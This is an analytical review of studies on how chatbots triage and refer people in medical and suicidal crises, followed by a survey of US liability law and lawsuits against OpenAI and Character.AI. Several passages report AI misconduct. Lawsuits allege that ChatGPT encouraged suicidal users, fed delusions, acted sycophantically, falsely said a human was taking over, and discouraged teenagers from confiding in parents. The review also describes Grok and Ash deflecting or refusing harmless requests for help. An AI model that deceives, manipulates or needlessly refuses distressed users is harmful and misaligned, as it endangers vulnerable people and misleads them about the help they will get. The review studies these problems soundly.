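In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health feature within days of its launch in January 2026. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood results. Three physicians rated how urgent each version was, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The team then varied the patient's race and sex, and sometimes added an obstacle such as poor insurance, or a remark from a friend or relative about how serious the problem was. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 answers.

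For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted only one level of urgency as correct. On those, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right 93% of the time about patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of the time about those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours, but only 35% of the time about patients who could stay at home and 48% of the time about emergencies. In 33 of the 64 answers about emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

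Those 64 answers came from four vignettes about two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check of textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

Remarks from friends and relatives also affected the advice. Where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3% to 13% when such remarks were included. About half of the shifts were towards less urgent care, though most stayed within the range the physicians accepted. This could matter in mental health, since a distressed user may well repeat a relative's view that they only need a holiday.

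In the suicide tests, ChatGPT did not reliably show its "Help is available" banner, which links to the 988 line and is separate from its written answer. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about a particular method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger. Across seven suicide scenarios, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, the reverse of what a clinician would want.

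For the 27-year-old, every written answer recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours, one of two answers the physicians had accepted as right, so the triage was acceptable even when the banner failed. The researchers counted only the banner, and some answers may have mentioned a crisis line in the text. But California requires a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and an operator could not safely rely on this banner to provide it.

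The version tested ran on a small model from the GPT-5 family. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that a newer model was better at recognising urgent cases, so the error rates may have fallen since.

### How the form of the answer changed the score

In the test, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argued that rules like these strongly affect the results. They gave the original 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had each case rewritten as a patient might put it, and a physician checked the rewrites.

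| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right on all 60 vignettes | Under-escalated on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, under the original rules | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of emergencies that the models under-escalated ranged from 17% to 50%. The free-text answers typically told the patient to seek care that day and to go to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. Two language models acting as judges had to convert this advice into one of the four letters, and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a small sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

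The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies because it depends on two illnesses, a forced choice and a standard that at least one other doctor disputes. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not show that ChatGPT Health is safe either, because they couldn't test it. It was unavailable in Australia, where they worked, so they tested models through the interfaces that companies sell to software developers. Those interfaces don't include the crisis banner, so their reply doesn't address the findings about it.

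They also found that 60% of the free-text answers were conditional, such as telling a patient to go to hospital if their blood sugar was above a certain level, and that 37% asked the patient a question. Both are normal in real triage, but neither earns credit in a test that scores only the first reply.

### When ordinary people do the asking

Most research does not involve users. Balan and Gumpel's *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care* reviewed 60 studies of ChatGPT and found that 50 were experiments with prompts, in which no patients or members of the public took part. ChatGPT was fairly good at deciding whether someone had a disorder but poor at judging its severity, especially for suicide risk. This makes it poorly suited to triage, which depends more on severity than on diagnosis.

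The largest test with real users is an Oxford trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to act out at home and asked them to choose between five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

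Given the full scenario without a human user, the models named a relevant illness in 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. People who used the same models named a relevant illness in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these users and named a relevant illness more often. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

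The researchers read 30 transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information. Two users in the trial described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Companies have replaced all three models since the trial ran in 2024. Newer models would probably score higher when given the full scenario, but the trial suggests that much of the loss in accuracy occurred in the exchange between the user and the chatbot. Chatbots would probably do worse with mental illness than they did in the trial, which used scenarios about gallstones, pneumonia and similar problems. Volunteers with a script have no reason to hide anything, but someone who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts may not mention them.

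Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients chose the right care 57% of the time, more often than the real people did, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a problem for companies that test chatbots on simulated users. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no results at the time.

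A smaller randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, compared ChatGPT with Ada, the symptom checker that went through outside review for European certification. People judged how urgent a case was, used one of the two products and then judged again. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 65% with Ada and stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users' accuracy on cases that needed no care fell from 16% to 8%. They may have become better at recognising emergencies, but the trial included too few to be sure.

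The trial also measured whether Ada's advice changed people's answers, which is close to measuring follow-through. People who started with the wrong answer and got the right one from Ada changed their minds only 37% of the time. So even a tool that always gave the right advice would leave many people with the wrong plan.

### Questions about suicide

One line of research uses 30 questions related to suicide, which 13 mental health clinicians had graded by how dangerous a direct answer would be. The questions range from requests for statistics, the safest, to requests for ways to make an attempt succeed, the most dangerous. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues put each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, through both the consumer product and the developer interface, and collected 30,000 responses (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application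 Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026).

Consumer products answered very-high-risk questions directly 4.6% of the time, and developer interfaces did so 24.8% of the time. For questions one risk level lower, the figures were 48% and 80%. Consumer products have extra safeguards around the model, and a small company that builds a wellness app on the same model gets few of them unless it adds its own. This supports the FDA's idea of testing the product people use instead of the underlying model.

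A chatbot can safely refuse a question without referring the person to help. When the consumer products answered a high-risk or very-high-risk question directly, 74% of the answers also pointed to a crisis service or a professional. One of the milder questions was a request for advice from someone having suicidal thoughts. The consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama nearly always gave substantive advice. Grok's consumer version never did in 100 attempts, although the same model did every time through the developer interface. The study counts a refusal that includes a helpline as an indirect response, so Grok's users may still have seen a helpline, but Grok deflected their request for help.

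The results also changed a lot between versions of one product. *Beyond Simulations*, a January 2026 study of the wellness chatbot Ash, put the same 30 questions to three successive OpenAI models. On high-risk questions, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. Testing GPT-5 would therefore not have shown how cautious its successor was.

Ash never answered a high-risk question directly, which matters for judging whether Illinois residents lost anything when it stopped serving the state. But Ash gave no direct answer to 20 of the 30 questions, and only 11 of the 30 were high-risk or very-high-risk, so at least nine of those 20 were milder. This may be sensible for an app whose users come to talk, but it may also frustrate someone who wants to know how to help a friend.

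These questions test whether a chatbot will give out dangerous information, but they are a poor measure of whether it can judge how much danger a person is in. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a June 2026 review, concludes that chatbots do adequately at the extremes of risk and fail in between. The good results at the extremes come largely from the study that first used the 30 graded questions. Chatbots did worse when researchers asked them to rate patients. In one study of veterans, older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every one of them.

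*Large language models for late-life depression*, a benchmark from September 2026, comes closest to testing mental health triage on recent products. It compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, on 90 responses each. ChatGPT's triage was right or acceptable in 80% of responses, Gemini's in 72% and Doubao's in 61%. ChatGPT under-escalated in 10% of responses and over-escalated in 8%. When a crisis response was needed, ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12 of 30 responses, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4. The cases were about depression in older people, so the figures may not hold for a sleepless 30-year-old who mentions hopelessness while asking for a therapist. None of these studies tested a message like that one, in which the warning signs come before an ordinary request.

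Giving a crisis number seems much easier than triage, but the number has to work where the user is. The 988 line serves the United States and Canada, so it doesn't help somebody in Munich or Brisbane. In one conversation from the Oxford trial, whose participants all lived in Britain, a chatbot recommended part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number. There is little published evidence on how often chatbots give the right local number, and the 30 graded questions don't help because they are all in English and many ask about the United States. Researchers could easily check this by sending the same message from 50 countries and comparing the numbers given with a current directory.

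### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's results from October 2025 look considerably better than most outside results. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with the company's desired behaviour, up from 77% for the version released that August. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that non-compliant responses about suicide had fallen by 65% in real use.

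OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate for ordinary users should be lower than the 9% in the test. But OpenAI also wrote the rules and the test, and software did the scoring. The clinicians it consulted agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 91% score partly measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's own view of a good answer. January's test of ChatGPT Health came about three months after these improvements, and the banner still failed to appear for 10 of 14 vignettes. The two results are compatible because OpenAI measured written responses and the banner is a separate safeguard. In August 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged that its detection software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

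Automated scoring may also be too generous. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, experts in suicide prevention and three chatbots rated 48 possible replies to a suicidal person. GPT-4o ranked the replies in nearly the same order as the experts but scored 40 of them higher than the experts did. GPT-4o is an old model, but if newer ones also score too high, a company that uses them as judges would reliably detect improvements in its chatbot but overestimate how good its replies were. The FDA may face the same problem if it lets language models judge devices.

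### Whether people go

No company appears to have published data on how many people contact a service after a general-purpose chatbot suggests one. The best evidence comes from other kinds of software.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* describes an experiment that Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock ran in August and September 2017 on Koko, an app where people help one another think differently about stressful situations. Software scanned posts for signs of a crisis, and moderators reviewed the unclear ones. This process identified 1,580 of the 29,304 people who posted, and the app showed all 1,580 a list of crisis services. It asked roughly half of them how likely they were to use the list, and only 22% chose "very likely".

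The others in that half could choose what was putting them off and read a short reply. For example, someone who feared that calling would bring the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Some hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among people who responded, reported use of crisis services was 23% higher in the group that had received the extra messages.

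This is encouraging for something so cheap, but only 41% of participants answered the follow-up question, and nobody could check their answers. People at high risk were slightly less likely to respond. Robert Morris, a co-author, also co-founded Koko.

A Dutch suicide prevention helpline then tried a similar message and got a different result. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous self-test on its website. About 70% score high for suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% open the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little interest in calling. Half received a reply tailored to their reason for not calling, and half received general advice. At the end, everyone could click a button to leave or to contact the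 helpline.

Of those who finished, 33% of the tailored group and 36% of the other group chose the helpline, a difference well within chance. If dropouts are counted as not choosing it, the figures are 20% and 24%. The tailored group did say they were more likely to call later. In both trials, then, the benefit appeared in self-reports, but it did not appear in the clicks recorded in the Dutch trial.

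About a third of both Dutch groups chose the helpline, far more than the usual share of self-test takers who reach its contact page. Asking people what was stopping them and then showing them the button may explain most of the difference. The trial can't confirm this, because both groups got the question and the button, and people who agree to join a study may be more willing to call. A chatbot company could easily test it by comparing a phone number in a paragraph with a button that starts the call.

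The Dutch participants had all scored above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but the most common reason they gave for not calling was that their problems weren't serious enough. This points to a major weakness in conditional advice, which newer chatbots often give. Someone told to "call 988 now if you feel unsafe, and otherwise book an appointment" has to rate their own danger without an objective measure like a blood sugar reading, and many of those at greatest risk will apparently choose the appointment.

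Some of Koko's researchers have since worked on a successor, ResourceBot. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues designed it to encourage people to use services such as 988 while they are having suicidal thoughts (*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 2024). The bot follows fixed rules and doesn't generate its own text.

People often don't follow referrals from humans either. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, describes one in which 44% of suicidal or distressed callers to the American national lifeline used the mental health care that counsellors had referred them to. Callers with health insurance were more likely to go. A chatbot whose users followed referrals at the same rate would be doing as well as trained counsellors, and cost would still keep some of the other users from getting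 care.

### Limbic's referrals

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can bring more people into care comes from Limbic Access, a British chatbot that therapy services put on their own websites. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (2024), published in Nature Medicine, covered 129,400 patients in England. According to C4TBH's summary of the same title, self-referrals rose by 15% at the 14 NHS services that used the chatbot and by 6% at 14 others that used an ordinary web form.

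The increase was larger for some minority groups. The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy*, a radio item about the study, gives rises of 179% for non-binary people and 29% for ethnic minorities. The first figure is so high partly because few non-binary people had referred themselves before. Some valued being able to ask for help without a human judging them.

The services weren't randomly assigned, so those that bought the chatbot may have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways. Everyone credited on the earlier version of Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues' paper worked for Limbic. The comparison group makes the result more believable than a before-and-after figure alone, but an independent trial would be better.

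Many referrals also don't lead to treatment. *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos* reports that in 2023 people made 1.8 million referrals to NHS Talking Therapies, the programme these services belong to. About 1.2 million people attended a first session and fewer than 700,000 a second. For a service that normally gets 10,000 referrals, a 15% rise instead of a 6% rise would bring 900 more. If those people attended at the same rates, about 600 would have an assessment and fewer than 350 would come back for treatment, which is still a real gain.

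The implications for ChatGPT are less clear. Visitors to a therapy service's website have already decided to look for therapy. Limbic's chatbot also collects standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety and attaches the answers to the referral for a clinician to read. Someone who mentions hopelessness to a general-purpose chatbot hasn't decided to look for therapy, and in the United States there may be no free service to receive the referral. The study is much stronger evidence for warm handoffs to a named service than for a chatbot's general suggestion to find a therapist.

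OpenAI has the data to answer part of this question. It could count how many users tap the 988 link and how many Trusted Contacts respond to an alert by contacting the user.

### False alarms and missed cases

The number of false alarms and missed cases a crisis detector produces depends on how rare crises are and on the detector's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Koko's software had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%.

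Take a million weekly users, and suppose that 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in crisis, which is OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Koko's figures would produce:

- 1,500 × 64% = 960 people in crisis flagged, and 540 missed;
- 998,500 × 2% = 19,970 false alerts;
- 960 ÷ (960 + 19,970) = 4.6% of alerts that are real.

Yet Jaroszewski and colleagues reported that 90% of the posts their software flagged were real crises. Both results can be correct, because the 90% figure implies that roughly a fifth of the posts in their test sample were crises, compared with 0.15% of people here. A company that quotes such a high figure should also say how common crises were in its test.

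The table below sets Koko's figures beside two invented settings, one looser and one stricter.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | In crisis and flagged | In crisis and missed | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 90% | 1,350 | 150 | 99,850 | 1.3% |
| Koko's figures | 64% | 98% | 960 | 540 | 19,970 | 4.6% |
| Strict | 40% | 99.9% | 600 | 900 | about 1,000 | 38% |

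Moving from Koko's figures to the loose setting finds 390 more people in crisis and adds 79,880 false alerts, or about 205 for each extra person found. Whether that is worth it depends on what the alert does. Showing a phone number to 205 people who don't need it seems reasonable if it reaches one who does. Sending 205 mistaken messages to people's relatives probably isn't, and telling 205 people to go to an emergency department would take up their night and, in the United States, leave them with a large bill. So it makes little sense for a company to use one threshold for all six routing functions. It should show the crisis number readily and require much stronger evidence before alerting a third person.

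Human review reduces false alerts but is expensive. At five minutes per case, a service with a billion weekly users would need about 44,000 full-time reviewers based on Koko's figures, or about 3,300 at the strict setting. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact reviewers as a small team, so either few users have enrolled or the feature's detector must be strict, which would mean it misses many people.

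The calculation understates false alerts because Koko's specificity applied to a single post, and people send chatbots many messages. If each harmless message had a 2% chance of causing a false alert, and the errors were independent, 64% of people who sent 50 messages in a week would set off at least one. Real errors cluster in certain users and topics, so the true figure would be lower, but a detector that scans every message still needs far higher specificity than one that judges a person once.

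Getting more flagged people to contact a crisis service can matter more than detecting more people at risk. Suppose one in ten of the 960 flagged people, or 96, contacts a crisis service, which is about the share of Dutch self-test takers who reach the helpline's contact page. Raising sensitivity from 64% to 90% would add 39 people, while doubling the share who make contact would add 96 without creating new false alerts. Most published tests measure detection and the wording of advice. Hardly any measure whether people then contact a service, the step at which, going by these figures, most people seem to be lost.

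Nobody outside the companies knows the real sensitivity of any major chatbot's crisis detection, and the companies may not know it either. To measure it, clinicians would have to look for people in danger among the conversations that the detector did not flag. At Koko's figures, about one unflagged user in 1,800 would be in crisis, so they would have to read the conversations of some 90,000 people to find 50 missed cases. They could cut that number by concentrating on conversations the detector had nearly flagged, but they would still be reading thousands of people's private messages without their knowledge. They would also find only people who had expressed danger in writing. To learn whether a referral prevented a death, they would need to know what happened to the people referred, and no published study of a general-purpose chatbot has tried to find out.

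## Who is liable when a referral fails

Families who sue over a failed referral must prove what the chatbot wrote, what it left out and what difference that made to the person using it. Dozens of such suits were pending in American courts by December 2026, and none against the maker of a general-purpose chatbot appears to have reached a verdict.

The grounds for suing depend on which step failed. Suppose the sleepless user who wants a therapist later comes to harm. The chatbot may have offered only sleep tips, suggested an appointment next month when the user needed help that night, or named a therapist who had no openings or had lost their licence. Or it may have booked Thursday's appointment but sent a summary that never arrived.

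| Failure | Possible defendants | Main grounds | Use against software so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | Chatbot company | Negligence, defective design | A judge let a design claim against Character.AI proceed |
| Wrong level of care | Chatbot company | Negligence, failure to warn | Suits pending |
| Unsuitable or unavailable clinician | The clinician, and the company that chose or supplied them | Malpractice, negligent referral, apparent authority | Agency, against Uber; negligent referral apparently never against a chatbot |
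| Dropped handoff | Chatbot company, booking service or clinic | Careless performance of a service, broken promise | A claim over a broken promise survived against Yahoo |

### When nobody suggests help

American law rarely obliges one person to rescue another, and California's Supreme Court applied that principle to referrals in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old counselled by his church's pastors, died by suicide, and his parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to make such a referral, and it was also reluctant to discourage people from offering help.

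OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is in the same position as the pastors. Families can answer that the court was protecting help that people give voluntarily and without payment, whereas OpenAI sells subscriptions. The state crisis laws also impose duties that did not exist in 1988, and some let injured users sue.

Causation is a harder obstacle. A family must normally show that a referral would more likely than not have prevented the death. In the Dutch helpline trial, most people did not choose the helpline even when shown a button for it, so a claim based only on a missing phone number would probably fail. The families suing OpenAI mostly go further and allege that the chatbot encouraged the person or kept talking when it should have stopped.

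### When the advice or the clinician is wrong

In the current suits, the clearest example of a chatbot's alleged failure to direct a user to needed care involves a physical illness. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Causation may be easier to prove here than after a suicide, because doctors can testify about what earlier treatment would have done.

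OpenAI will probably point to its usage policy, which prohibits using its products for advice that requires a professional licence (McKay, 2025, *A New Mental Health Rx?*). That argument looks weaker now that the company offers a health tab and advertises the model's skill at recognising urgent cases. In another suit, over the death of a woman with epilepsy, her parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it planned how she should reduce her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Courts sometimes treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, so licensing law might matter in such a suit even if no regulator ever enforced it against OpenAI.

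The older doctrine of negligent referral covers bad choices of clinician. A doctor who refers a patient to a colleague is generally not responsible for the colleague's mistakes unless the doctor knew, or should have known, that the colleague was unfit. In *Tormo v. Yormark* (1975), a New York lawyer passed an injured client to a New Jersey lawyer, who stole the settlement money. A federal court held that the New York lawyer had to take care in choosing the other lawyer. He could normally rely on the other lawyer's licence, but not if he knew that lawyer was under indictment.

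Checking that therapists are licensed before naming them is a modest standard for a chatbot company to meet, because state boards publish who holds a licence and software could look it up. A company that skipped the check would have little excuse. Referring someone to a therapist with no openings is a weaker basis for a suit, unless the wasted time caused harm.

Companies that supply clinicians face a broader rule. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be liable for independent contractors if it presents them as its own and the customer relies on that. In *Petrovich v. Share Health Plan* (1999), a patient sued her health insurance plan over a late diagnosis of cancer. The Illinois Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because the plan had presented itself as the provider of her care without telling her that its doctors were independent. In February 2026, a federal jury in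 Phoenix similarly held the software platform Uber responsible for a driver's assault on a passenger because the driver was its agent, although Uber classes its drivers as independent contractors.

Telehealth companies usually contract with a separate professional practice that employs the clinicians, since many states bar ordinary companies from practising medicine. The company can then call itself a technology supplier and leave the patient to sue the clinician for malpractice. Patients can still hold the company liable by showing that it made the clinician appear to be its agent (apparent authority), that it vetted the clinician carelessly, or that its own rules, such as a limit on the length of visits, caused harm. Clinicians owe patients no less care by video than in person. In *White v. Harris* (2011), a teenage girl died by suicide months after a psychiatrist saw her once, by video,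 for a research study. The Vermont Supreme Court held that the single session was enough to create a duty of care.

These cases suggest little risk of liability for a company whose chatbot shows an outside directory, especially if the chatbot states clearly that the therapists are independent. OpenAI would face a much greater risk if it built the network of therapists it considered in 2025, because users would reach the therapists through ChatGPT and might well think of them as OpenAI's.

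### When a company starts to help and stops

A person with no duty to help can take on that duty by starting to help. In most states, anyone who undertakes a service to protect another person must use reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger or if the other person relies on the service. OpenAI's Trusted Contact looks like such a service. If a reviewer approved a notice to the user's sister and the software never sent it, the user's family could argue that everyone had relied on the alert and made no other plan. OpenAI would reply that it only aims to review cases within an hour and never guaranteed an alert.

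Cecilia Barnes tried a similar argument against Yahoo after her former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her. A Yahoo employee promised to have them removed, but nothing happened for about two months. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a federal appeals court rejected her claim that Yahoo had been careless in helping her, because removing posts is a publisher's job and federal law protects publishers of other people's posts. The court let her pursue a claim over the broken promise.

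Zane Shamblin, aged 23, died by suicide after a long conversation with ChatGPT. In one of the suits against OpenAI, his family alleges that the chatbot told him a human was taking over the conversation, although it had no way to arrange that. Promising a handoff that doesn't happen may be worse than offering none, because someone who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it.

### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

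Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had sent Character.AI's chatbots many messages about suicide, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. In July she refused to let the companies appeal early (George Mason University, 2026). The parties settled on undisclosed terms in January 2026, before an appeals court had reviewed her reasoning or a jury had heard the evidence.

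Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations or alert anyone.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had told the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, and that by his own account he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' accounts can be true. If they are, the case tests whether repeating a referral is enough when the user plainly isn't following it. A human counsellor whose client ignored the same advice a hundred times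 would be expected to try something else, but a counsellor also has a duty of care, which OpenAI denies having.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to agree with users. The claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. In the suits for the three who survived, the complaint is that ChatGPT fed their delusions when it should have interrupted them.

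At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of the California cases, which lets one judge manage the evidence and shared legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift thought the litigation could last for years.

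Some newer suits allege harms that would be harder for a crisis detector to prevent. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family says that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If he never wrote plainly about harming himself, a system that looks for explicit statements might not have referred him for help.

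### The states' suits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, the state is asking a court to find that the company breached a duty of care to Floridians and that its sale of ChatGPT is a public nuisance. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate suit, using the same lawyers and many identical passages. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Texas sued later that month.

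The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists failing to discourage suicide among the harms that the states cite as proof. *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or authorities, which would be the opposite of a referral.

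Arizona's deception claim does not require it to prove the hardest part of a family's case, that a parent would have saved a particular child if ChatGPT had suggested that the child talk to one. But the allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide. The states doubt that this version is any safer, and OpenAI says it wants policies that apply to the whole industry. None of the states appears to have won a ruling on the merits yet.

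### Whether a chatbot is a product, and whether its words are speech

Strict product liability would help families because they would have to prove only that a defect in the company's product caused the harm, not that the company was careless. But it generally doesn't apply to services. OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

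*Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that in Garcia's case, Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Other lawyers read her ruling more cautiously, and an analysis on Mondaq calls the product question still open. One trial judge issued the ruling before hearing any evidence, so it does not bind other courts.

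Her distinction would divide the four failures unevenly. A court can examine the design of a chatbot that cannot stop a conversation or alert a parent. A sentence telling someone to wait until next week is closer to expression, so a family might have to prove ordinary negligence. Lawyers would try to present bad triage as a design fault too, arguing that the company trained the model to reassure people too readily.

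The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. It is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Conway said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism quotes her. She decided only that the companies had not established the protection at that early stage, so Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, overstates the ruling when it says she found the output unprotected. The question has returned in a Florida federal court, where a widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She argues that free speech cannot shield OpenAI, while OpenAI says in a related suit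 that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence is harder to make when a user has told the chatbot directly that they are suicidal.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Social media companies have relied on it for decades, but courts have recently let plaintiffs avoid it by suing over a service's design instead of its users' posts. In a 2023 *Order granting and denying in part*, a federal judge considered social media companies' features one by one, letting claims about weak parental controls proceed while blocking others. In March 2026, juries awarded $375 million in New Mexico and $6 million in California, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

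Section 230's protection for content written by others is hard to apply to a chatbot because the company's own model writes the answer. A company can still argue that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, and Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that the plaintiffs in a Florida State University case expected OpenAI to invoke the section. But a service loses the protection if it helped to create the content, even in part, and a reply that ChatGPT composed for one user probably meets that test.

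The Section 230 defence is strongest for routing. If a directory wrongly lists a therapist as accepting new patients and the chatbot repeats the entry, the error came from someone else. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), an appeals court held that Section 230 protected a website whose software had recommended a discussion group where a user met the dealer who sold him fatal drugs. A chatbot that displayed a directory's results unchanged could cite that case. If it added that the first therapist sounded ideal for someone with insomnia, that sentence would be the chatbot's own content. Section 230 therefore protects plain listing most and triage least.

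### The incentive to offer less

These rules make a hotline number the safest response for a company. A company that shows 988 doesn't choose a clinician or promise further help, but if it books an appointment or alerts a relative, it takes on duties that it can breach.

Suppose 100,000 users ask a chatbot for a therapist. If it only lists therapists, perhaps 20,000 users reach one. If it books appointments for them, 40,000 do, but the software loses the bookings of another 400. These numbers are invented, but the pattern would be common. Booking helps 20,000 more people, yet each of the 400 has a possible claim, while the 80,000 who gave up on the list have almost no claim.

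Better detection creates a similar problem. The Raines are using OpenAI's flags as evidence of what it knew, and a company that had never scanned the messages would have no flags to disclose. Public claims about safety are also risky, since the states are suing over statements they call misleading.

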